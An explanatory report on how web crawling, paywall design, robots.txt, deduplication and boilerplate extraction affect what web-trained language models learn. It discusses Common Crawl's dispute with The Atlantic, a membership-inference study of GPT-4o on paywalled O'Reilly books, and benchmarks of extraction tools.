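# How paywalls and scraped boilerplate distort what web-trained models learn about the world

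## How web pages become a model's knowledge

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns most of what it can state about the world from an enormous body of text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Most of that text comes from the web. Companies and researchers gather it with crawlers, automated programs that request one page after another and save whatever the servers send back. The saved collection is called a crawl.

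The best-known crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that gives its archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of this archive. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT was developed. It is harder to establish how much the newest commercial models rely on it. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, which describes a public training dataset of three trillion tokens, complained that the makers of proprietary models disclose little or nothing about their data. A detailed account of the process therefore has to rely on open models.

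Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the county has approved a new bridge. The page can drop out of the process at many points before a model answers a question about the bridge.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

The archive holds only part of the web. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) announced a crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). About a third of those pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist.

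Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and scores each one. The score is based mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links it takes to reach a domain from the rest of the web. For a domain x, it is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other domain y, where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A domain that links directly to a newspaper's domain adds 1 to the newspaper's score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no path to it adds nothing. The score determines whether Common Crawl includes a domain in a crawl and how many of its pages it takes, though it never takes a whole site.

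Addresses that the crawler has not fetched for some time gain extra points, but it returns less and less often to pages that do not change (Common Crawl, 2026), such as old news reports. One month's crawl is therefore poor evidence of what the whole archive contains.

A well-linked site is also not necessarily useful for training. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from inside Common Crawl, Ostendorff (2026) examined 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024. For each host, he compared the share of known pages the crawler had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or close to no relation. He estimated that the crawl had left 58 million good pages unfetched at addresses it already knew. Among the neglected hosts he could classify, news outlets and scholarly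 repositories dominated, and sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of the shortfall but only 6.1% of hosts.

These figures are rough. They assume that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, Ostendorff's keyword method left about 80% of the material unclassified, and "quality" means only that a classifier predicts a page will be useful for training. Part of the gap may also come from site owners' own rules or from limits on how much load the crawler may put on a server. Common Crawl gives both as reasons why highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls. Even so, a newspaper without a paywall can have few pages in the archive because the crawler's budget ran out before it reached others, such as the page about the bridge.

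### What robots.txt does

Before it requests pages from a site, a compliant crawler downloads a text file named robots.txt, in which the owner lists the parts of the site that particular crawlers should not visit. According to Common Crawl's *CCBot* page, an owner can exclude Common Crawl's crawler with two lines: "User-agent: CCBot", which names the crawler, and "Disallow: /", which covers every page. A crawler that finds no rule under its own name follows the rules for all crawlers, if the file has any.

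A robots.txt file is a request and cannot block crawlers. *RFC 9309*, the published standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who wants to control access needs something like a password. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but not every crawler operator does. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Kim and colleagues placed controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and tracked which bots fetched and obeyed them. Compliance varied by category of bot.

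In IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, the owners of 41.3% of the sites in the sample ask CCBot not to crawl them. Owners can do this whether or not they charge readers. The bridge report may be free to read and still be missing from the crawl because of those two lines, while the crawler can still request an article on a subscription site that doesn't have them.

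A block also works only from the day the owner adds it. Model builders usually combine crawls that go back years, so a newspaper article that Common Crawl saved in 2021 stays available after the newspaper blocks the crawler in 2024, unless Common Crawl deletes it. The New York Times pressed Common Crawl to delete its articles, and Common Crawl has since been in a public dispute with The Atlantic over paywalled articles in the archive.

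Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a shared robots.txt line for refusing AI training. The companies have set different timelines for honouring it, and publishers will still have to rely on them to comply.

### From stored page to training text

If Common Crawl fetches the newspaper's page, it stores the HTML that the server sent, usually without the images, in a format called WARC. It also publishes a plain-text version. In the August 2026 crawl, the compressed text is about 7% of the size of the compressed WARC files, which gives a rough idea of how little of a web page is readable text.

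*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI on its open model of that name, describes how crawled web pages become training text. The institute's engineers started with 104 of Common Crawl's crawls. They ran extraction software, which turns HTML into plain text and ideally keeps the article while dropping the menus and cookie notices around it. They then used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. After that, they removed copies, a step called deduplication.

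| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left (billions) |
| --- | --- |
| Starting collection | 252.6 |
| After the rules on address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 |

If forty newspapers run the same agency report about the bridge, and their pages differ only in the header and footer, the near-copy step of deduplication groups those pages and keeps the one that the crawler saved most recently. The surviving copy may come from neither the agency nor the newspaper that broke the story. The last step cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

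The remaining text was still more than the engineers wanted to use, and not in the proportions they wanted. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels using a classifier's scores. To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each model did on a set of test tasks, and used the results to predict the best mixture. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web itself does. The engineers also repeated the pages with the highest scores. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The bridge report might therefore reach the model several times, once or never, and the tests used to choose the mixture do not measure how well it covers county news.

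The final training text contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages supplied about 76% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. The PDFs came from a separate crawl that obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls, so the training text included only scholarship that was openly available.

### What the model keeps

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each point in this text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p(token | preceding tokens), which is near zero when the model gave the right token a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training reduces the total of these penalties over the whole text.

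The model "knows" what the bridge costs to the extent that its weights make the right figure a likely continuation when the bridge comes up; no one enters the figure into a table. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can state from its weights alone. Because the penalties add up, a passage that appears ten times counts ten times. A token in a cookie notice counts as much as a token in the sentence about the bridge's cost, though the model has little left to learn from the notice once it predicts it almost perfectly.

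How well a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, in any wording. Deduplication removes copies of a text but keeps articles that state the same fact in different words. If ten outlets each write their own report on a county's decision to build a bridge, the training text may include the cost of the bridge ten times, and losing one report to a paywall probably matters little. But if only one newspaper reported that engineers had warned against the design, losing that article removes the fact from the training text. The number of articles missing from a crawl is therefore a poor estimate of how many facts the model will lack.

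Training text also usually reaches the model without a record of its source. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a new web dataset, compares it with four widely used ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and lists none of the four as extracting metadata, such as a publication date, from the page. A sentence about the bridge may name the newspaper, and style offers some clues, but otherwise the model receives a careful investigation and a careless rewrite of it in the same form, as a sequence of tokens to predict.

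### Looking a page up

Many AI products supplement a model's parametric knowledge with retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches for documents and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model answers using both. Publishers and AI companies often call this grounding in their licences.

A paywall affects pretraining and retrieval differently. In pretraining, the harm depends on what a crawler received months or years earlier and on whether other pages carried the same facts. The trained model has no record that the bridge article broke off after two paragraphs. In retrieval, the harm depends on what the server sends at the time of the request. If it sends only the opening lines, the answer can draw only on those lines unless the search finds another account. But the system has the page's address and the truncated text, so it can tell the user that the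 article was incomplete.

Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, describes four uses that a site owner can control separately: training, indexing for web search, AI answers built from a search index, and fetches triggered by a user's request. She finds that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it, so she advises owners who want to stop those fetchers to block them at the server. OpenAI and Perplexity hold that the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and Google states in its documentation that such fetchers generally ignore them, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots comply, according to the trade news site PPC Land. An article can therefore be closed to a company's training crawler but open to the same company's chatbot, so whether one can read it is weak evidence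 of whether the other can.

### Two distortions

A crawl can miss valuable text or capture only part of it, because the server sent only a headline and a few opening lines, robots.txt disallowed the crawler, or the crawler never reached the page. It can also collect the same worthless text many times. When Soldaini and colleagues built Dolma, one step that deletes repeated paragraphs removed about 70% of the paragraphs in their web data, most of them headers and navigation menus.

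Drawing a conclusion about models from either observation takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. The first is whether the distortion occurs and survives filtering. The second is whether it changes what the model knows, since other pages may carry the same facts and a model may need very little capacity to learn to predict a navigation menu. The third is whether it changes what the model says about its own knowledge, so that it answers with the same confidence whether its training data included a whole article or only the first two paragraphs.

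## What a crawler receives from a paywalled page

Whether a paywall stops a crawler from saving an article depends on where the website checks whether a visitor has a subscription. If the website's server does the checking, it can withhold the article. If code in the visitor's browser does it, the server has already sent the whole article, and a crawler that doesn't run the code can save all of it.

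### Kinds of paywall

Media Operator's trade guide for publishers, *Comparing server-side and client-side paywall technology*, explains that a site with a client-side paywall delivers the complete article to the browser, checks whether the visitor has permission to read it, and hides the text if not. A server-side paywall checks first and sends visitors who have not paid only a teaser, made up of the headline and opening lines. Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance*, which advises publishers on how much to show for free, calls the free opening the "lead-in", which is typically a few sentences.

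Publishers also choose whom to charge and when. A hard paywall allows no free articles, while a metered paywall allows a few. Google suggests six to ten a month for most daily news publishers. A registration wall asks for an account instead of money, and Google counts it as a paywall too. Some publishers combine these approaches, charging only for certain topics or authors.

A publisher could enforce any of these rules in the browser or on the server, but the news sites tested in *Keeping out the Masses* (Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) enforced soft paywalls in the browser and hard ones on the server. Of the 115 paywalled sites the paper examined by hand, 66.7% used soft paywalls, mostly meters, 15.7% used hard ones and 16.6% used a mixture. Its attempts to get past the paywalls of 32 news sites succeeded on all 28 soft ones and none of the four hard ones.

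Deleting cookies got past three quarters of the soft paywalls. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and reads on the next visit, and many meters use one to count the articles a reader has opened. Common Crawl's crawler never sends cookies, so these meters count each of its visits as the first. The figures are seven years old, and four hard paywalls are too few to support a general rule. Publishers have had good reason to tighten their paywalls since then. But the study explains why a crawler could reach so much subscription journalism in the years when Common Crawl collected the material for the first chatbots.

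Search traffic gave publishers a reason to build paywalls this way, because a search engine can't rank an article it can't read. The documentation for *content paywall*, an add-on for the widely used website-building system Drupal, presents the weakness as a feature. The add-on shortens articles with JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, so that bots without JavaScript "can still see content". The documentation acknowledges that knowledgeable readers can get around the paywall by switching JavaScript off.

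Publishers can use stricter designs and still keep their search traffic. A server can recognise Google's crawler and send the full article to it alone. Google permits this if the publisher labels the paywalled part in the page's code, according to its *Structured data for subscription and paywalled content (CreativeWork)*. Without the label, Google may treat the page as an attempt to deceive its search engine. Piano, which sells paywall software, describes another option, in which the browser loads the article text only after the server has confirmed the reader's access. In August 2025 Google warned publishers that sending the full text and hiding it "isn't a reliable way to limit access", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025).

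### Barriers that are not paywalls

Two other barriers don't depend on whether the reader has paid. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask a named crawler to stay away, and a compliant crawler never requests the article. Active blocking works without the crawler's cooperation. The site's server, or a company that handles its traffic, identifies the visitor as a bot and refuses to send the page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a tool for blocking AI crawlers in 2024. PPC Land reported that a year later Cloudflare began letting site owners charge crawlers for each page, with separate settings for Common Crawl's CCBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and others.

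### One article under each regime

Suppose a county newspaper publishes a 1,000-word report on a new bridge and offers the first 80 words as a teaser. CCBot requests the page. It obeys robots.txt and doesn't log in, send cookies or run JavaScript.

| Barrier | What the server does | What enters the archive as page text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Sends the article | 1,000 words |
| Client-side paywall | Sends the article with code to hide it | 1,000 words |
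| Metered paywall that counts visits with a cookie | Treats CCBot as a new reader and sends the article | 1,000 words |
| Server-side paywall | Sends the teaser and a subscription prompt | 80 words and the prompt |
| Paywall that loads the text after a check | Sends the page without the rest of the article | 80 words, or only a headline |
| Registration wall that redirects visitors | Points CCBot to a login page | No article; perhaps the login page under its own address |
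| robots.txt rule against CCBot | Gets no request for the article | Nothing |
| Active blocking | Sends an error | Nothing; the error goes into a separate set of files |

In the first five cases, the crawler also receives the menus and notices around the article. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists the separate set mentioned in the last row, with 2.75 tebibytes of unsuccessful responses kept apart from 87.78 tebibytes of ordinary page captures. A developer who trains on the ordinary captures therefore avoids most error pages without filtering. This works only if the server marks the response as an error. If the server sends "please verify that you are human" with the code for success, the archive stores that sentence as the page.

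The server-side case is the problematic one for a language model because the archive holds a real page, under the right headline, with only 80 words of accurate, well-written text. If the reporter put the cost of the bridge in the second sentence and the engineers' objections in the fifteenth, the crawl includes the cost but not the objections, and the 80 words may not indicate that anyone objected.

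The timing of a crawl can also change what it captures. In *Questions on News Common Crawl data* (Zhang, 2025), a student who had found no subscription content in the archive asked Common Crawl's mailing list whether it held any. Rich Skrenta, the organisation's executive director, answered that publishers often leave new articles open to attract crawlers and search traffic, then move them behind the paywall after 7 to 30 days. CCBot sometimes arrives while they are open, though he gave no figures for how often. Other sites make paid articles free after a period, and the Drupal add-on has a setting for this. The same article may therefore appear in full in one month's crawl and as a teaser in another's.

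### The Atlantic's investigation and Common Crawl's reply

On November 4, 2025, The Atlantic published "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work", an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner. In the opening, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, Reisner accuses Common Crawl of having "opened a back door" through which AI companies could train on paywalled articles. He searched the archive and, according to PPC Land, found millions of articles from outlets including The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, The New Yorker, Harper's and The Atlantic. He attributed this to client-side paywalls. On many news sites, the full text reaches the browser before the code that checks for a subscription runs, and Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code.

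Reisner also found that Common Crawl's archive still held large quantities of articles from publishers who had asked for their deletion. The New York Times asked in July 2023, and in November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, asked in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's attorney wrote to it that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Common Crawl told other publishers that the removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete. The storage system records when each file last changed, and Reisner found no sign that Common Crawl had modified any content file since 2016.

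He also tested the search tool on Common Crawl's website, which is the only way for people without technical skills to look inside the archive. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained Times articles. The tool gave similarly false results for more than 1,000 other domains, many of which belonged to publishers that had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

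Common Crawl answered the same day with *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), which called several of the claims false and misleading. Skrenta wrote that CCBot collects publicly accessible pages and does not log in to websites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method designed to evade access restrictions. He said the archive's files can't be edited after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. According to Skrenta, a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl builds its search indexes and does not indicate what it stores.

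Six months earlier, Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, asked Common Crawl's public mailing list how the crawler handles subscription sites. Greg Lindahl, a Common Crawl engineer, replied that some paywalls "aren't paywalls if you don't execute javascript". If such a site has not blocked CCBot in robots.txt, he wrote, the crawler "will have no idea that there is a paywall".

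Both sides agree that the crawler doesn't log in or run the code that hides the article, and that it saves whatever the server sends. Part of their remaining disagreement is about definitions. Reisner calls an article paywalled if readers ordinarily have to pay for it, while Skrenta calls a page public if the server will send it to anyone who asks. The same Wall Street Journal article can meet both definitions, so "we do not scrape paywalled material" and "the archive contains millions of paywalled articles" contradict each other less than they appear to. Reisner's usage is more informative for working out what a model could have learned, because it identifies text that subscribers pay for and the archive holds anyway. The figure of "millions" is his own count, and Common Crawl gave no other figure in its reply.

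The dispute over deletion is harder to explain. If "removed" meant only that the search tool no longer listed an article, the percentages could be accurate even though the files hadn't changed. But the attorney's email referred to removal from "the data archive", and Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the percentages came from. Skrenta's reply also doesn't dispute that the old files still contain the articles. AI developers download those files in bulk, so hiding an address from the search tool doesn't keep the article out of a training dataset.

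Publishers have since taken up both complaints through their trade bodies. In late April 2026, the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of a group that included CNN, NBC and USA Today (Bloomberg, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). Its demands included deletion on request and terms of use that prohibit AI uses (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*). In June, a second letter from Digital Content Next, which represents many large American publishers, told Common Crawl to stop collecting and sharing members' "copyrighted, paywalled, subscriber-only, or otherwise protected content" and to delete what it already had. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reported that the group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's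 statements about removal amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment specifically on the letter.

These letters are legal demands and add no new count of articles, but they matter for the future of the archive. Common Crawl now publishes a registry of site owners who have opted out, and one entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news websites. In August 2025, Lindahl had advised the mailing list not to use any New York Times material from past crawls. Developers can choose whether to follow such advice.

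### Paywalled books in a commercial model

Finding an article in Common Crawl doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, since developers filter the archive heavily and commercial ones rarely publish the result. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, instead tested whether OpenAI's models recognise paywalled text, using 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computing manuals. The publisher lets anyone read chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, but limits the rest to subscribers.

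DE-COP is a multiple-choice test. The model sees four versions of a passage of about 120 words: the original and three paraphrases written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It must pick the version that appears word for word in the named book. The test repeats the question for all 24 orderings of the four answers, so that a preference for answer "A" can't affect the result. The passage's score is the share of orderings in which the model picks the original.

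Random guessing would score 25%. A high score alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because a capable model can often tell human prose from a paraphrase without having seen either. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its training data ended in October 2023. The test is therefore whether it scores even higher on books published before that date.

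Rosenblat and colleagues measured this with a statistic called AUROC. Take one book published before the cutoff and one published after it, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the earlier book has the higher average score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(earlier > later) + ½ P(earlier = later)

A value of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two groups at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. GPT-4o reached 0.82 on the paywalled text. Pairing each of the 19 earlier books with each of the five later ones gives 95 pairs, and a value of 0.82 means the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of them.

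| Model | Free previews | Paywalled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are very wide. For GPT-4o on paywalled text, the result held up when the researchers left out any single book or used different models to write the paraphrases. When they shuffled the labels "before" and "after" among the books 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a value as high. Draft chapters of two of the five "later" books were online before the cutoff, so GPT-4o may have trained on parts of them, which would probably have lowered the measured value.

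Rosenblat and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures for GPT-4o as descriptive, "not as causal evidence that paywall status itself drives the effect". They warn against concluding that OpenAI's model knew the paywalled text better than the free text, perhaps because OpenAI had sought it out. The free and paywalled passages are different kinds of writing. The free previews consist largely of chapter openings, and their most common three-word phrase is "in this chapter".

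To see how much this mattered, the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled passage after it, since adjacent passages differ much less in style. The advantage for paywalled text disappeared. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.80 on the free passages and 0.74 on the paywalled ones, a difference well within the margin of error. When they compared chapter four, which is free, with the paywalled text of chapters three and five, the paywalled text scored higher (0.67 against 0.57), but this result was also too uncertain to count as a difference.

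Similar recognition on both sides of the boundary is roughly what one would expect if the model had trained on whole books, which have no such boundary. But with so few books, the test could easily have missed a real difference. LibGen, an online library of pirated works, had copies of all the books tested, and OpenAI had no licence from O'Reilly at the time. Rosenblat and colleagues say the model could also have seen the text more innocently, in quotations on other websites or passages that users pasted into ChatGPT. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the publisher whose books they tested, and its foundation paid for part of the work.

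The study provides modest evidence that GPT-4o was trained on text O'Reilly had never offered for free, but no evidence that a crawler got through the company's paywall. Text can reach a training dataset without passing through the publisher's website, in which case the paywall's design makes no difference.

### How many crawled articles are teasers?

No one appears to have published a count of how many news pages in a large crawl are teasers, and the closest figures measure something else.

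Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, had people visit the websites behind three public training datasets and note which had paywalls. Sites with paywalls supplied an estimated 4.1% of the tokens in C4, 4.9% in RefinedWeb and 10.8% in Dolma. Paywalls were more common among the biggest sources, appearing on 24.6% of the top 2,000 sites and 1.6% of a random sample. The token percentages count all text taken from a site with a paywall, including free articles, full subscriber articles and teasers. Some of the text may also be older than the paywall, since C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl.

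Researchers who collect news pages tend to record failures without separating their causes. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, reports 293 addresses where extraction failed. That total includes paywall and login pages, where the server responds but sends no document. A teaser might not count as a failure, because it has a clean body of text that extraction software can treat as a short article and report as a success.

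The best place to look is probably the collection that Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) built in *Infini-News* from Common Crawl's separate news archive. It contains 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, and anyone with access can search it for an exact phrase in a fraction of a second. They state that the collection "inherently lacks paywalled content from premium outlets", but they don't report checking this. The claim fits poorly with what Reisner found in Common Crawl's archives and with Lindahl's description of the crawler.

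A researcher could begin by searching the collection for prompts such as "subscribe to continue reading" and checking the length of the texts that contain them. The median article has 1,995 characters, whereas an 80-word teaser has around 500. The resulting estimate would be rough. The extraction software that Lazzaroni and colleagues used is meant to delete such prompts, so the search would miss many teasers. Some matches would be complete articles from behind client-side paywalls with the prompt still attached, and length would not always distinguish these from teasers because many news reports are short.

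The label that Google asks publishers to put in their code would allow a better test. It consists of the line "isAccessibleForFree": false and the name of the section of the page that is for subscribers. The test needs the original HTML, which Common Crawl also publishes:

1. Select the news pages that carry the label.
2. Find the named section in each page and count its words.
3. Class the page as a full article if the section holds several paragraphs, and as a likely teaser if it is empty, missing or holds only a subscription prompt.
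4. Compare a random sample with the articles as subscribers see them, to find out how often this rule is wrong.
5. Report the results for each outlet, and by the number of days between publication and crawl.

For the bridge report, step 2 would find about 920 words in the subscriber section if the paywall were client-side and none if it were server-side. Step 5 would test Skrenta's claim that many articles are open for the first few weeks. Pages that Common Crawl cut off for their size would have to be left out, because they could be mistaken for teasers. Its limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since then.

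The method would miss publishers that don't use the label and the growing number that block CCBot altogether. Lazzaroni and colleagues found that the monthly number of articles began to fall around mid-2023, when many news publishers added rules against CCBot, though they don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the drop. An outlet that blocks the crawler adds no teasers to the archive, so the share of teasers could fall even as more journalism went missing.

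Whether an article is in a model's training data depends on whether the developer collected its text, from any source, and chose to keep it, so a paywalled article may still be included. An experiment that sorts news outlets by whether they charge readers, and assumes that models were not trained on articles from those that do, would misclassify a good deal of text.

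## Boilerplate and teasers: what cleaning removes and what it leaves

On news pages, extraction software separates the article from the surrounding menus and notices fairly well. Many of the notices it misses repeat from page to page, so later steps can catch them. A teaser is much harder to catch because it reads like ordinary reporting.

### What counts as boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that repeats across pages and is not what those pages are about. An agency report carried by forty newspapers is a duplicated article, not boilerplate, because it is the subject of every page it appears on, though the copies can make one source look like many. Spam is worthless, but it usually isn't boilerplate either, because it is the whole purpose of its page and a spammer can generate different text for every page. A teaser for a report about a bridge isn't boilerplate because it appears on one page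 and is about the bridge, but it is missing the rest of the report.

Some dataset builders make the same distinctions. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, with one set of labels for text that extraction kept by mistake, such as menus and footers, and another for missing content, including "Truncated Snippets". In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sort pages into 24 formats, with separate classes for spam, legal notices and truncated pages.

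The same words can be boilerplate on one page and content on another. A reporter's biography is boilerplate when a newspaper prints it under all her articles, but it is the main text of her profile page. For *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had people mark the main content of 7,887 web pages and gave them two rules for such cases. Annotators kept anything integral to the page's main document, such as a research paper's author information and references, but removed copyright footers. They also kept what people had written and removed what software had generated, such as timestamps.

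Under those rules, a correction notice such as "An earlier version of this article misstated the cost of the bridge" is content because an editor wrote it for one article, even though it is short, sits at the bottom of the page and opens with the same words as most other corrections. A disclaimer that a financial site prints under every article is boilerplate, but the site's page of legal terms consists mostly of such text. A table can be content, like a list of builders' bids for the bridge, or boilerplate, like share prices in the margin of every page. Some sites also use tables only for layout.

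A subscription prompt is boilerplate by this definition, since the newspaper shows it under hundreds of articles. But it also indicates that the text above it is incomplete.

### How extractors choose what to keep

An HTML page is a tree of nested elements. The page contains a header, a main column and a footer, the main column contains paragraphs, and the paragraphs contain links. Older extractors divide this tree into blocks and measure each one. Two common measures are:

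text density = characters of text ÷ number of HTML tags

link density = characters inside links ÷ all characters in the block

A menu contains only links, so its link density is 1. A 400-character news paragraph with one 20-character link has a link density of 0.05.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors used to build large public datasets. jusText checks each block's length, link density and proportion of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of" that appear more often in full sentences than in menus. A second pass classifies doubtful blocks based on their neighbours. Trafilatura applies rules to the HTML tree and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. It is meant to keep lists, tables and comments as well as sentences. Resiliparse, designed for speed, uses simple rules about tags and patterns in the page's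 code.

Suppose the county newspaper has a server-side paywall and sends the page below. The right-hand column shows what rules like jusText's would probably do with it.

| Text on the page | Share of text in links | After cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home · News · Sport · Obituaries · Subscribe | 100% | Removed |
| We use cookies. Accept all · Settings | About half | Removed |
| County approves $48 million bridge | 0% | Kept as a heading |
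| The county commission voted 4 to 1 on Tuesday to replace the bridge at Mill Road, which has carried no heavy trucks since the spring. The new bridge will cost $48 million and carry two lanes of traffic and a footpath. Work will begin in March and last about two years. Drivers will use the crossing at Fenton, six miles downstream, until the new bridge opens. The commissioners heard from more than 30 residents at the meeting before the vote. | 0% | Kept |
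| You have reached the end of the free part of this story. To read the rest, and to help us keep sending reporters to the meetings where the county spends your money, please subscribe for $1 a week. | 0% | Kept |
| Most read: Storm closes schools · Diner to reopen · Hawks win again | Nearly 100% | Removed |
| © 2026. All rights reserved. | 0% | Removed as too short |

The extractor keeps the prompt because, by these measures, it looks like journalism. It consists of ordinary sentences full of stopwords, contains no link (the button beneath it is a separate element), and sits next to a paragraph that the extractor also keeps. Rules about the HTML tree might remove the prompt if the newspaper's developers named its element "paywall", but probably not if they named it "box-3".

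A better extractor would delete the subscription prompt, but that would also remove the only sign that the report continued.

Newer extractors use a language model to judge what a block means. The one that Ma and colleagues built, MinerU-HTML, works in four steps:

1. Software deletes elements that rarely hold the article, such as scripts and page headers, along with most of the code that controls appearance.
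2. It splits the rest into blocks and shortens long ones. For a long paragraph, it keeps only the first 200 characters.
3. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other". The software blocks any other answer, so the model can't add text of its own.
4. The software returns to the original page and keeps the "main" blocks in full.

The first two steps reduce the average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735. Running even a small model on all of Common Crawl would still take too much compute, so Ma and colleagues group pages that a site built from the same template, run the model on one page per group and turn its labels into rules for the others. They estimate that the model then has to process only 0.4% of pages. As a result, a newspaper's subscription prompt will probably disappear from all the articles that share a template or from none of them.

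### Testing extractors against human judgement

Ma and colleagues scored extractors on the 7,887 pages by comparing runs of five tokens in the output with runs of five tokens in the text that annotators had marked. Precision, P, is the share of the output that belongs there, and recall, R, is the share of the marked text that the extractor found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A leftover menu lowers P and a lost paragraph lowers R. MinerU-HTML scored 0.8182, Trafilatura 0.6358 and Resiliparse 0.6233.

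MinerU-HTML's lead over Trafilatura is much smaller in an outside test. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 extractors on 1,497 pages, counting matching words regardless of their order. MinerU-HTML scored 0.827 and Trafilatura 0.791. Foley's own extractor scored highest, at 0.859, but he had tuned it on the same pages. On articles, MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura scored almost the same, at 0.928 and 0.924. The difference came from other kinds of page, especially forums, where MinerU-HTML scored 0.794 and Trafilatura 0.575. Some extractors treat the code that marks a comment as a sign of boilerplate, but comments are the main content of a forum. For newspaper articles, then, Trafilatura's older rules work nearly as well as a model that needs far more computing power.

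### Does better extraction make a better model?

Ma and colleagues ran MinerU-HTML and Trafilatura on the same two Common Crawl crawls, then filtered and deduplicated both outputs in the same way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each and gave both models 13 standard tests. The model trained on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.82%, and the one trained on Trafilatura's averaged 49.74%. The gain was largest in general knowledge, at 1.93 points, and was about half a point or less in reasoning and reading comprehension.

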